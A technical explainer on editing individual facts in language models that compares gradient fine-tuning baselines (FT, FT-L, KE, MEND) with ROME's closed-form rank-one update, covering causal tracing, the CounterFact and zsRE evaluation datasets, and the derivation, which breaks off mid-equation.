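# Editing a fact in a language model: raising the answer's probability by gradient descent versus writing the memory directly

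## What a stored fact is, and what an edit must do

Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing one fact in a trained language model by altering its weights, without changing its other behaviour. Models contain mistakes and go out of date, and retraining one to correct a single answer is too expensive. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that might still favour "Theresa May" when asked who the British prime minister is. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) defined the problem as a task, with measures for evaluating it.

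Fine-tuning edits a fact by adjusting the model's weights in small gradient descent steps until the new answer becomes probable. A very different approach treats a layer of the model as a memory and uses a formula to compute the weight change that replaces what the memory returns for the subject.

### From a prompt to an answer

A typical language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers use "stored fact" to mean a regularity in those probabilities, rather than an entry in a table of facts. For example, after "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", the model favours "Ankara". They write this fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Gazi University, headquartered in, Ankara).

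A model can complete a fact correctly without giving the answer a very high probability. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) collected 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. The model gave the right token an average probability of 27 per cent.

Inside the model, each token has a vector, and the vector passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Every layer adds two things to it:

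$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), which processes each token's vector separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so later tokens cannot affect a token's vector.

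The MLP consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)})\big)$$

The function $\gamma$ normalises the input. $W_{fc}$ expands it, typically to four times its length, $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, and $W_{proj}$ brings the result back to the original length. The layer's output is $W_{proj}k$, where $k$ is the long vector that $\sigma$ produces.

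### The second matrix as a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that this arrangement can be read as a memory. In their interpretation, each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to certain patterns in the text, and each key is paired with a value in the second matrix. The layer's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly its key responded. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, found the 25 text fragments that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, one key responded to text ending in a time range, and another to text about television shows.

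However, the memory does not store each fact in its own key-value pair. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 pairs in a layer. In at least roughly 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value in it.

Meng and colleagues work with the whole matrix instead. For them the key is the full vector $k$ that enters $W_{proj}$, and the value is the full vector $v$ that comes out. This is an old idea from the 1970s, the linear associative memory: one matrix $W$ can hold many pairs at once, provided that $Wk_j \approx v_j$ for each of them, and the best such matrix minimises

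$$\sum_j \lVert W k_j - v_j \rVert^2$$

The use of "key" and "value" still varies. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses "keys" for the activations in the middle and "values" for the separate vectors that make up the second matrix. The whole-matrix sense is the useful one for editing, because changing a fact then means making $W$ return a different vector for that fact's key.

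This is still a model of the layer, and it rests on an assumption, because nobody has the list of pairs that pre-training put into the matrix. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) assume that pre-training left $W$ at the least-squares optimum, and they estimate the statistics of the old keys from a sample of text.

In "Gazi University is headquartered in", the subject's last token comes before any mention of headquarters. Attention only runs backwards, so the key, which is the vector at that token, can encode the subject but not the question. The value therefore has to contain several facts about the university, from which later layers select the one the prompt calls for.

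### Causal tracing

The evidence that this token matters comes from causal tracing, an experiment in which Meng and colleagues run the model three times on the same factual prompt. In the clean run, they save every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens to garble the subject. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. Over the 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent, and restoring the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 raised it by 8.7 percentage points. They then restored MLP outputs or attention outputs separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points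 and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. The strong effect of middle-layer MLPs at this token was a surprise, whereas the strong effects of vectors at the end of the prompt were expected because the answer comes next.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced what happens next. First, the early MLPs add information about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. In the middle and upper layers, close to half of the 50 words this vector most favours occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Then information about the relation moves to the final token of the prompt. Last, attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute from the subject's vector. When they blocked attention from the final token to the subject in those layers, the answer's probability fell by up to 60 per cent.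 They saw the extraction step in about 70 per cent of predictions, so it is a common route to the answer but not the only one.

The tracing result is also an average, and some facts depart from it. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". Whole families of models may differ too. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models and found the familiar pattern in GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributed more than the MLPs did. In one check, severing those attention layers barely changed the effect, and the importance of attention showed up again only when they zeroed the modules' outputs altogether. I would therefore not rely on the exact layers, but most closed-form methods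 still write at the subject's last token. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing does not identify the best layer to edit.

### One record and three tests

CounterFact is a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for testing editors. Record 1067 specifies a false fact to write into the model, that Gazi University's headquarters is in Glasgow instead of Ankara. The editor receives the first prompt in the table below and the target answer, "Glasgow". The remaining prompts are only for testing.

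| Prompt | Role | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The headquarters of Gazi University is in | edit prompt | Glasgow |
| Gazi University is headquartered in | paraphrase | Glasgow |
| The headquarter of Gazi University is located in | paraphrase | Glasgow |
| Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in | neighbourhood prompt | Ankara |
| AnadoluJet's headquarters are in | neighbourhood prompt | Ankara |
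| The headquarter of TRT Haber is located in | neighbourhood prompt | Ankara |

The record has ten neighbourhood prompts in all. The others concern a second television channel, a bank (twice), the national intelligence organisation, the Turkish Red Crescent and two football clubs, one of which has "Ankara" in its name.

Efficacy is whether the edit works on the edit prompt itself. CounterFact counts an edit as successful if the edited model gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara". Paraphrase generalisation requires the same result after a reworded prompt. Locality, or specificity, requires "Ankara" to remain more probable than "Glasgow" after a neighbourhood prompt. The names differ between papers, and "reliability" has two meanings. Mitchell and colleagues use it for efficacy, while De Cao and colleagues use it for changing a fact without disturbing the others.

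An edited model can easily pass two of these tests while failing the third. If it answers "Glasgow" to everything, it has perfect efficacy and generalisation but fails on locality. A model that gives the new answer only when it sees the exact edit prompt fails on generalisation, despite perfect scores on the other two. Meng and colleagues therefore combine the three scores in a harmonic mean, which drops sharply when any one of them is low.

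The comparison is lenient. If the edited model gives "Glasgow" 3 per cent and "Ankara" 2 per cent, the edit counts as a success, even if the model would write some other word. Meng and colleagues therefore also report the average gap between the two probabilities. They also have the model continue open-ended prompts, such as "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating", to see whether the text fits the new fact and stays fluent.

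A subtler limit is that the paraphrases always keep the exact wording of the subject, as Hase and colleagues point out. They reword the relation and often put unrelated text in front, but a prompt about "Gazi University" always uses that name. The key at the subject's last token depends mostly on the name, so the test suits an editor that writes to this key. It doesn't show what happens when someone refers to the university in another way.

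### zsRE and CounterFact

Most published results come from two datasets, zsRE and CounterFact. *Editing Knowledge Representation of Language Model via Rephrased Prefix Prompts* (2024) describes them as the most widely used and reports that almost every method has been tested on both.

The older of the two, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), was originally built to train systems that extract facts from text. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*. Crowd workers wrote question templates for whole relations, such as "What is x's alma mater?", and the researchers filled in the names automatically. They paid about $1,250 for 1,192 usable templates covering 120 relations, and used these to generate more than 30 million examples.

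De Cao and colleagues adapted the dataset for editing and added rewordings made by back-translation, which means translating a question into another language and back. In the version that Meng and colleagues use, each record holds a question, a rewording, the true answer and an unrelated question to test locality. In one record, the question is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" (1958), and the locality question is about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike. Editing a fact about a Swiss tank is unlikely to affect the answer to that. The dataset's weakness is that an editor can damage every neighbouring fact and still score well, because the locality questions are drawn at random.

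CounterFact addresses this weakness with neighbourhood prompts, which ask about other subjects that share the old answer. Meng and colleagues took subjects, relations and prompt templates from the ParaRel collection, and queried the database Wikidata to find these other subjects. They expected such subjects to lie close to the edited one in the model's internal space, and so to be the first affected by a careless edit.

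False targets make the test harder. Earlier tests often asked for an answer that the model already rated as likely, so a small change was enough. "Glasgow" starts out much less likely than "Ankara", so the edit has to change the model's probabilities more. The dataset has 21,919 records, nearly all with a subject of their own, but only 749 different objects.

### Two choices behind every editor

An editor has to settle what to optimise and how to change the weights. People often run these together.

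It can optimise the answer's probability, by minimising the output-probability objective

$$-\log P(\text{Glasgow} \mid \text{The headquarters of Gazi University is in})$$

An editor can optimise either the answer's probability or the memory's content. The first uses a loss that depends only on the model's output. For the second, the editor takes the key $k$ for Gazi University, chooses a target value $v$, and requires that $W_{proj}k = v$ while other keys keep their values as nearly as possible. The editor can change the weights by repeated gradient steps or compute the whole change at once with a formula.

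Plain fine-tuning raises the answer's probability by changing the weights through gradient descent. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of Meng and colleagues, changes the weights with a formula, but it still uses gradient descent on the answer's probability to find the value to write, because nobody can look up which vector stands for "headquartered in Glasgow". With the weights frozen, ROME substitutes a trial vector for the MLP's output at the subject's last token and adjusts that vector until "Glasgow" becomes likely, with a penalty that discourages other changes to the subject. The formula then writes the resulting vector into the weights. MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, also starts with gradient descent on the answer's probability, then writes thousands of facts together and spreads each over several layers.

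Other methods combine these choices differently. MEND, from Mitchell and colleagues, uses a small network to transform the ordinary fine-tuning gradient, then applies the result to the weights in a single step. They train that network beforehand on other edits, rewarding changes that carry over to rewordings and leave unrelated answers alone. De Cao and colleagues also feed the gradient to a trained network, and report that a version without the gradient learned far too slowly. Step-by-step optimisation can also be used to write the memory directly. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used it on convolutional networks to solve the same constrained least-squares problem that ROME solves with a formula.

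Fine-tuning and ROME both raise the answer's probability, but fine-tuning does it by adjusting a whole matrix of weights and ROME by adjusting a single vector.

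## Fine-tuning one layer to raise the answer's probability

Fine-tuning needs an edit prompt, a target answer and a choice of which weights to change. Meng and colleagues ran a simple version, FT, as a baseline for ROME. It changes only one layer's $W_{proj}$ matrix, which has about 10 million weights in GPT-2 XL. They tried different layers on 50 CounterFact records and chose layer 1 for GPT-2 XL and layer 21 (counting from 0) for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers. They point out that limiting the change to MLP weights already gives fine-tuning an advantage over changing weights blindly.

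### One edit, step by step

For the edit that changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters to Glasgow, the loss is $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives "Glasgow" after the edit prompt. This assumes for simplicity that "Glasgow" is a single token. A starting probability of 0.1 per cent means a loss of about 6.9.

The backward pass then computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It starts from the model's final scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, which the model converts into probabilities. The derivative of the loss is $p - 1$ for the target's score and $p_v$ for the score of any other token $v$. If "Glasgow" has 0.1 per cent and "Ankara" 27 per cent, these derivatives are −0.999 and 0.27. A step against the gradient therefore pushes the score for "Glasgow" up strongly and the score for "Ankara" down less strongly. The chain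 rule carries these derivatives back through the layers to the matrix the editor wants to change.

Meng and colleagues then update the weights using Adam with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$. Adam is a common variant of gradient descent that sets the step size separately for each weight. They run the prompt through the changed model and repeat the process until the loss reaches 0.03. At that point the model gives "Glasgow" a probability of about 97 per cent, since $e^{-0.03} \approx 0.97$.

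That is a very high target, compared with GPT-2 XL's average of 27 per cent on facts it completes correctly.

### The gradient as a sum over tokens

The matrix that changes is the one that turns keys into values, so its gradient has a simple form. Write $W$ for $W_{proj}$ in the chosen layer, and $k_i$ for the key at token $i$ of the edit prompt. The layer returns $m_i = Wk_i$ at that token. Let

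$$\delta_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i}$$

be the error vector at token $i$: it gives the direction in which a change to the layer's output there would raise the loss fastest. A small change $dW$ alters each output by $dW\,k_i$, and so alters the loss by

$$dL = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i^{\top}\, dW\, k_i$$

for a prompt of $n$ tokens. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i k_i^{\top}$$

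Each term in the sum is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of an error vector and a key. The loss depends only on the prediction after the last token, but earlier tokens also contribute terms because attention in later layers carries information from them to the end of the prompt.

The keys stay fixed throughout the edit. They depend on the layers below, on this layer's attention and on its first MLP matrix, none of which the editor touches. The error vectors do change from step to step. After any number of steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the total change is

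$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad u_i = -\eta \sum_t \delta_i^{(t)}$$

where $\delta_i^{(t)}$ is the error vector at step $t$. However long the editor runs, it can only attach new outputs to the keys of the edit prompt. Those keys include the subject's, but also those of "headquarters", "is" and "in".

### Imprint and shift

The content an edit writes into the layer depends on the error vectors. In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) translated these vectors into words using the logit lens, which treats an internal vector as if it had come out of the last layer and shows which tokens it favours. They took 100 prompts and target answers from CounterFact and ran one backward pass for each, without Adam, on GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B.

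They describe how an MLP learns from a prompt as "imprint and shift". The imprint happens in the first MLP matrix, where the update adds or subtracts copies of the layer's inputs. This changes how strongly the layer's neurons respond to similar inputs later. The shift happens in the second matrix, where the update subtracts the error vectors from the stored values, which moves the layer's output towards the target answer. FT doesn't change the first matrix, so only the shift applies to FT.

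The algebra shows why the shift points towards the target. At the top of the model, ignoring normalisation, the error vector at the last token is a weighted sum of token embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens):

$$\sum_v p_v e_v - e_{target}$$

Subtracting this from the weights adds the target's embedding and removes some of the embeddings of the words the model currently expects. The residual stream carries the same vector back to earlier layers, where other terms are added to it. Katz and colleagues give an example in which they edit Llama 2 to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". The error vectors at "for" rank "Barcelona" highest, "Argentina" near the top, and "Paris" almost last in the vocabulary. The update subtracts these vectors, so it raises "Paris" and lowers the other two. Across the GPT-2 XL prompts, the last token's error vector ranked the target among the least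 probable tokens in most layers. The pattern was weaker in the first few layers, where the logit lens is less reliable.

If the shift is mostly the target's embedding, an editor should be able to skip the backward pass. Katz and colleagues tested this by multiplying the embedding of the target answer by the last token's key and adding the result directly to a layer's second matrix. On 1,000 CounterFact records, the edit worked on the edit prompt 99.4 per cent of the time, the same as ROME, but it did less well on paraphrases and neighbourhood prompts. A simple update is therefore enough to make a model produce a word after one prompt, and Katz and colleagues warn that such results can make it hard to distinguish editing a fact from merely shifting the output.

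They also measured the length of the error vector at each token. In GPT-2 XL, most of the update comes from the subject's tokens in the early layers and from the prompt's last token around the second quarter of the layers, while the error vectors at most other tokens are close to zero. In a smaller GPT-2 model, again editing "Lionel Messi plays for", the error vectors at layer 14 had length 0.165 at both "Messi" and "for", and no more than 0.067 at any other token. This update therefore writes as strongly to the key of "for" as to the key of "Messi", even though "for" is not specific to Messi.

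### How the edit could reach other subjects

Suppose somebody now asks the edited model about another organisation. If the layer's key at some token of the new prompt is $q$, the output there changes by

$$\Delta W q = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\,(k_i^{\top} q)$$

The size of the change depends on how much $q$ overlaps with each key of the edit prompt. If $q$ is orthogonal to all of them, the layer's output at that token doesn't change.

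The prompt "The headquarters of AnadoluJet is in" starts with the same three words as the edit prompt. Since later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, the keys at those three words are the same in both prompts, and the layer's output there changes by the same amount. The keys at "is" and "in" differ because they come after different subjects, but they probably still overlap a great deal. The change the edit made to the output at "in" would then also appear for AnadoluJet and push its answer towards "Glasgow".

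This is an inference from the algebra that neither Meng and colleagues nor Katz and colleagues tested. The measurements of error vectors suggest that "headquarters" matters little in this prompt and that damage to neighbouring facts more likely comes through the final "in". They also suggest that the risk of damage depends on the layer. An edit to layer 1 of GPT-2 XL should fall mostly on the subject's keys, whereas an edit to layer 21 of GPT-J, three-quarters of the way up, probably falls mostly on the last token. Consistent with this, FT damaged neighbouring facts much more in GPT-J than in GPT-2 XL, but the two models also differ in other ways.

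Meng and colleagues give an example of this kind of spread. They edited GPT-2 XL with the statement "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", then prompted it with the same wording about another physicist, Robert Millikan. Before the edit, the model had described Millikan as an astronomer. After fine-tuning, it described his field as "the study of the physical and biological aspects of the human mind". (They label this sample as unconstrained fine-tuning in the figure, but attribute it to the version with a cap on weight changes in the text.) This is a single sample, and they did not ask the fine-tuned model about Millikan in different wording. A proper test would compare the damage to the same neighbours when the prompts use the edit's wording and when they use different wording.

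Adam's first step divides each entry of the gradient by its own size, leaving only its sign. Nearly every weight therefore moves by about the learning rate, 0.0005, however large or small its gradient was. The resulting update is generally no longer a combination of the prompt's keys, so it can change the layer's output for keys that have no overlap with them. De Cao and colleagues saw this with RMSProp, a similar optimiser. Fine-tuning changed the whole model almost uniformly, although the raw gradients were concentrated in the first encoder layer and the last decoder layer. The gradient's direction began to matter only after a couple of steps, and most edits needed just one.

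Some of the structure does survive. If one token dominated the gradient, Adam's first step would be

$$-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta)\,\mathrm{sign}(k)^{\top}$$

This still has rank one, and its effect on another key depends on how well that key matches the pattern of signs in $k$. The argument about shared words should therefore hold roughly under Adam.

### Many weight changes fit the same answer

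The loss depends on $W$ only through the $n$ vectors $Wk_1, \dots, Wk_n$. Adding a change $E$ to $W$ therefore leaves the loss unchanged if $Ek_i = 0$ for every token of the prompt, whatever $E$ does to the rest of the model. In GPT-2 XL a key has 6,400 entries and the edit prompt has only about ten tokens, so $W$ can change along all but about ten dimensions of the key space without affecting the loss. Plain gradient descent doesn't change $W$ along those dimensions, but Adam does.

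Even without the free directions, very different changes can bring "Glasgow" to 97 per cent:

- The layer could return a new value for the key at "University", the subject's last token, so that later layers find "Glasgow" when they look up the headquarters. This changes the recalled fact. It should carry over to a paraphrase, which contains the same subject, and leave AnadoluJet alone.
- It could return something close to the embedding of "Glasgow" at the final "in". Many paraphrases end in the same word, so they may change too, but so may questions about every other organisation.
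- It could make a small change at each token, with none large enough to matter by itself. The changes add up on the edit prompt, but a reworded prompt contains only some of them and may keep the old answer.

All three solutions have the same loss, and the objective has no term for paraphrases or neighbours that would favour the first. Which solution fine-tuning reaches therefore depends on other factors, such as the layer, the optimiser and when training stops.

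Katz and colleagues compared fine-tuning at layers 0 and 35 of GPT-2 XL. Fine-tuning layer 0 made the new answer the most probable one on 96 per cent of edit prompts but only 7 per cent of paraphrases, and barely changed the model's accuracy on neighbourhood prompts. Fine-tuning layer 35 made the new answer the most probable one on 100 per cent of edit prompts but only 46 per cent of paraphrases, and roughly halved accuracy on neighbourhood prompts. The layer 35 result is what one would expect if the edit had mostly attached the answer to the end of the prompt. The layer 0 result is harder to explain, because the error vectors there are largest at the subject's tokens, yet the edit rarely carried over to paraphrases. Writing to the subject's key is evidently not enough by itself to change the fact.

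Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, found something similar in BERT-Base, a 12-layer model that fills in missing words. They first trained it on a collection of facts, then fine-tuned one layer at a time to change 32 of them. The model learned 78 per cent of the new facts when they changed layer 0 or layer 5, and 83 per cent when they changed layer 11. Its accuracy on all the other facts fell from about 50 per cent to 0.4 per cent with layer 0, 15 per cent with layer 5 and 1 per cent with layer 11.

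### Capping the change in each weight

One remedy is to add a condition to the objective. Ideally, Zhu and colleagues would have required the loss on unedited facts to rise by no more than a small amount. Checking that during training is expensive, so they limited how far the weights could move instead. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the edited ones, their problem is

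$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(x_j;\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the training examples for the new facts. The condition means that no single weight may change by more than $\epsilon$. After each Adam step, the editor moves any weight that has gone too far back to the nearest permitted value. They also tried a limit on the overall length of the change, but the cap on individual weights gave more stable results.

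The reasoning is that a model whose weights have barely changed should give nearly the same answers as before. How well this works depends on $\epsilon$. The table gives their results for changing 32 facts by fine-tuning layer 0 of BERT-Base, without the extra training on facts. Before the edits, the model got 29 per cent of all the facts right.

| Cap on each weight's change | New facts right (%) | Unedited facts right (%) |
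|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.6 | 27.8 |
| 0.002 | 58.1 | 23.5 |
| 0.004 | 71.3 | 17.7 |
| none | 75.0 | 0.3 |

The cap helps a lot. At 0.004 the model learns almost as many new facts as it does without a cap, and it keeps more than half of its accuracy on the others. But no setting lets the model learn the new facts and fully keep its accuracy on the others. Zhu and colleagues also derived a finer limit, which weights each change by its effect on the loss for other facts. Computing it exactly was impractical, and the approximation they used did no better than the simple cap.

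Meng and colleagues adopted the cap for a second baseline, FT-L. They chose layer 0 in both models, with $\epsilon = 5\times10^{-4}$ for GPT-2 XL and $5\times10^{-5}$ for GPT-J, and kept the learning rate at $5\times10^{-4}$. The cap is therefore the same size as Adam's first step in GPT-2 XL and ten times smaller in GPT-J. These settings imply that the first step takes most weights to the edge of their permitted range, and that later steps can only move them within it. As a result, the cap spreads the edit thinly over the whole matrix instead of concentrating it on the subject's key.

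De Cao and colleagues object to the principle of keeping weight changes small, because a neural network is highly nonlinear and a tiny change in its weights can produce completely different outputs on many inputs. Tiny changes can also add up without any nonlinearity, since each entry of the layer's output in FT-L is a sum over 6,400 weights. De Cao and colleagues trained two versions of their own editor, one that had to keep the weights close to the originals, measured by overall distance, and one that had to keep the model's output probabilities close. On fact-checking and question answering, the first preserved fewer than half of the model's other predictions, and the second preserved about 98 per cent. This is strong evidence against relying on distance between weights in a trained editor. It is weaker evidence against capped fine-tuning, which preserved more predictions than uncapped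 fine-tuning when both were applied to all the layers, although more of its edits failed on question answering.

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng and colleagues replaced the cap with a softer limit, weight decay, which is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. They tuned its strength for 10,000 simultaneous edits, noting that the best strength depends heavily on the number of edits because more edits need a larger change. According to *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons* (2025), fine-tuning editors still usually protect other facts by limiting the range of the change, because knowledge unrelated to the edit is difficult to measure.

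### Learning to correct the gradient

KnowledgeEditor (KE), by De Cao and colleagues, and MEND each train a network to transform the gradient, and they include the missing requirements in that training.

In KE, the network reads the prompt, the old answer and the new one. For each weight matrix with gradient $G$, it produces a mask $A$, an offset $B$ and a gate $s$ between 0 and 1, which together give the change

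$$\Delta W = s\,(A \odot G + B)$$

The mask multiplies the gradient entry by entry ($\odot$). Both $A$ and $B$ have rank one, so the network outputs a few vectors instead of a full matrix. De Cao and colleagues train the network to make the new answer likely on the prompt, and optionally on paraphrases, while keeping the model's output probabilities on other inputs within a set margin of the originals. They shrink the margin by a fifth whenever more than 90 per cent of edits succeed. The trained editor's updates differ greatly from the raw gradient. They are sparser and fall mainly on the attention weights that determine which tokens the model attends to.

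MEND uses the sum over tokens directly. A network that took in a full $d \times d$ gradient would be enormous: Mitchell and colleagues calculate that even a linear one producing a rank-one change would need $2d^3$ parameters, which is two trillion when $d$ is 10,000. They therefore give the network one token's key and error vector at a time, only $2d$ numbers. It returns an altered pair, $\tilde{k}_i$ and $\tilde{\delta}_i$, and the edit becomes

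$$\Delta W = -\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{\delta}_i \tilde{k}_i^{\top}$$

with a learned step size $\alpha$ for each layer. The network starts out returning its inputs unchanged, apart from a rescaling, so training begins close to ordinary fine-tuning. Because it can alter the keys, MEND need not attach the new answer to the keys that the prompt happens to contain. In principle it could learn to play down words like "in" and strengthen the subject.

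Whether it does so depends on its training examples. The training loss is

$$0.1 \times \big(-\log P_{edited}(y' \mid x')\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{original}(\cdot \mid x_{loc}) \,\Vert\, P_{edited}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big)$$

Here $x'$ is a reworded prompt with answer $y'$, and $x_{loc}$ is an input whose answer should stay the same. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the edited model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The paraphrase term penalizes edits that work only on the exact edit prompt. But Mitchell and colleagues draw $x_{loc}$ at random, so, as with zsRE's locality questions, an editor can keep this loss low and still give the new answer for the subject's neighbours. In the samples that Meng and colleagues print, editing the fact about Pierre Curie with either KE or MEND made the model give Robert Millikan's area of work as "medicine".

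## Writing a fact into a layer with a closed-form update

ROME changes a single $W_{proj}$ matrix so that the layer returns a new value for the subject's key. Unlike KE and MEND, it needs no training on other edits. Meng and colleagues apply it to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, which is at the centre of the MLP effect they found with causal tracing. One edit takes about two seconds on a single GPU. The method chooses a key, finds a value and then inserts the pair.

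### Choosing the key

To get a key for Gazi University, ROME runs text containing the name through the model and reads the vector that enters $W_{proj}$ at the name's last token. This vector depends on whatever comes before the name, so ROME averages it over several contexts:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject and each $x_j$ is a short random passage that the model generated. Meng and colleagues use 20 passages, half of them five tokens long and half ten. When they left the passages out, ROME's combined score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Using more passages or longer ones made almost no difference.

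The average key represents the subject in general, but each prompt produces its own key, and the edit works only as far as that key resembles the average. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) measured how much rewording the edit prompt changes the subject's key, using GPT-J and 500 records from MQuAKE, a dataset that tests edits with follow-up questions. The mean cosine similarity between the keys for the original and reworded prompts was about 0.80 at layer 5 and about 0.50 at layer 25. ROME also generalised less well when it edited later layers. These results are a good reason to edit an early layer, and the standard settings for GPT-J use layer 5.

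ROME's accuracy also depends on which token it writes at. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything is Editable*, moved the write from the subject's last token to the last token of the question. Accuracy fell from 77.9 to 44.1 per cent on the edited question and from 68.4 to 23.6 per cent on paraphrases.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) tests edits in a different kind of model, which starts from a row of masked words and fills them in over several steps. Attention in these models runs in both directions, so the vector at the subject can already contain information about the rest of the question. Even so, edits again worked best at the subject's last token, in the early to middle MLP layers.

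### Finding the value

The second step is the search by gradient descent for a vector $z$ that, as the MLP's output at the subject's last token, minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{z}(\text{Glasgow} \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{z}(\cdot \mid p')\,\Vert\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

$P_z$ is the model's output with $z$ in place, $P$ is its normal output, and $p$ is the edit prompt. The first term is the output-probability objective that fine-tuning uses, averaged over the random passages. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes changing what the subject is. The prompt $p'$ is "Gazi University is a", and the penalty grows as the model's predictions after those words move away from the originals.

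The search changes only the entries of $z$ (1,600 in GPT-2 XL) and leaves the weights fixed. Apart from the penalty, the gradient for $z$ is the error vector at the subject's last token, whereas FT's gradient has a term for every token of the prompt. ROME therefore cannot attach "Glasgow" to the final "in", because the activations at that token change only as a result of the new vector at "University".

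For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues run Adam for at most 20 steps and stop early if the loss reaches 0.05. A loss that low requires an average probability of about 95 per cent for "Glasgow". This is close to FT's target of 97 per cent, so ROME can over-optimise its value as FT can over-optimise its weights.

The penalty covers a single prompt, and the edit can still change how the model describes the subject. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*. After the ROME edit, the model produced a continuation in which Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". They call this essence drift, and they also saw it after fine-tuning, when the model almost always described the game as something else.

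A value also fits only the conditions under which the editor optimised it. Park and Jo first searched for a value with every word of the new answer masked. Edits with one-token answers succeeded about as often as in ordinary language models, but performance dropped much more steeply as answers grew longer. To produce "Inter Miami", for example, a diffusion model may fill in one word while the other is still masked, and the search had not included that case. When Park and Jo added partly masked answers to the optimisation, they recovered much of the lost performance. The problem rarely appears on CounterFact, because about 98 per cent of its target answers are a single token in the diffusion model they examined.

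One vector can also produce only a limited amount of text. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) report in *AnyEdit* that even leading editing methods perform poorly on answers of more than 100 tokens. They split the answer into chunks, of 40 tokens in one model, and find a separate vector for each.

### Inserting the pair

Once ROME has the key $k_*$ and the value $v_*$, it computes the weight change with a formula. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already stored in the layer and the columns of $V$ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that the old matrix $W$ is the least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that it satisfies the normal equation

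$$W K K^{\top} = V K^{\top}$$

The new matrix $\hat W$ has to return $v_*$ exactly for $k_*$, and should otherwise fit the old pairs as well as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W}\; \tfrac12\lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

This is a standard problem, least squares with an equality constraint. Introduce a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero:

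$$\hat W K K^{\top} = V K^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the normal equation removes the unknown values $V$. With $C = KK^{\top}$, this leaves

$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Since $C$ is symmetric, and assuming it has an inverse,

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

Putting this into the constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$ gives the remaining unknown:

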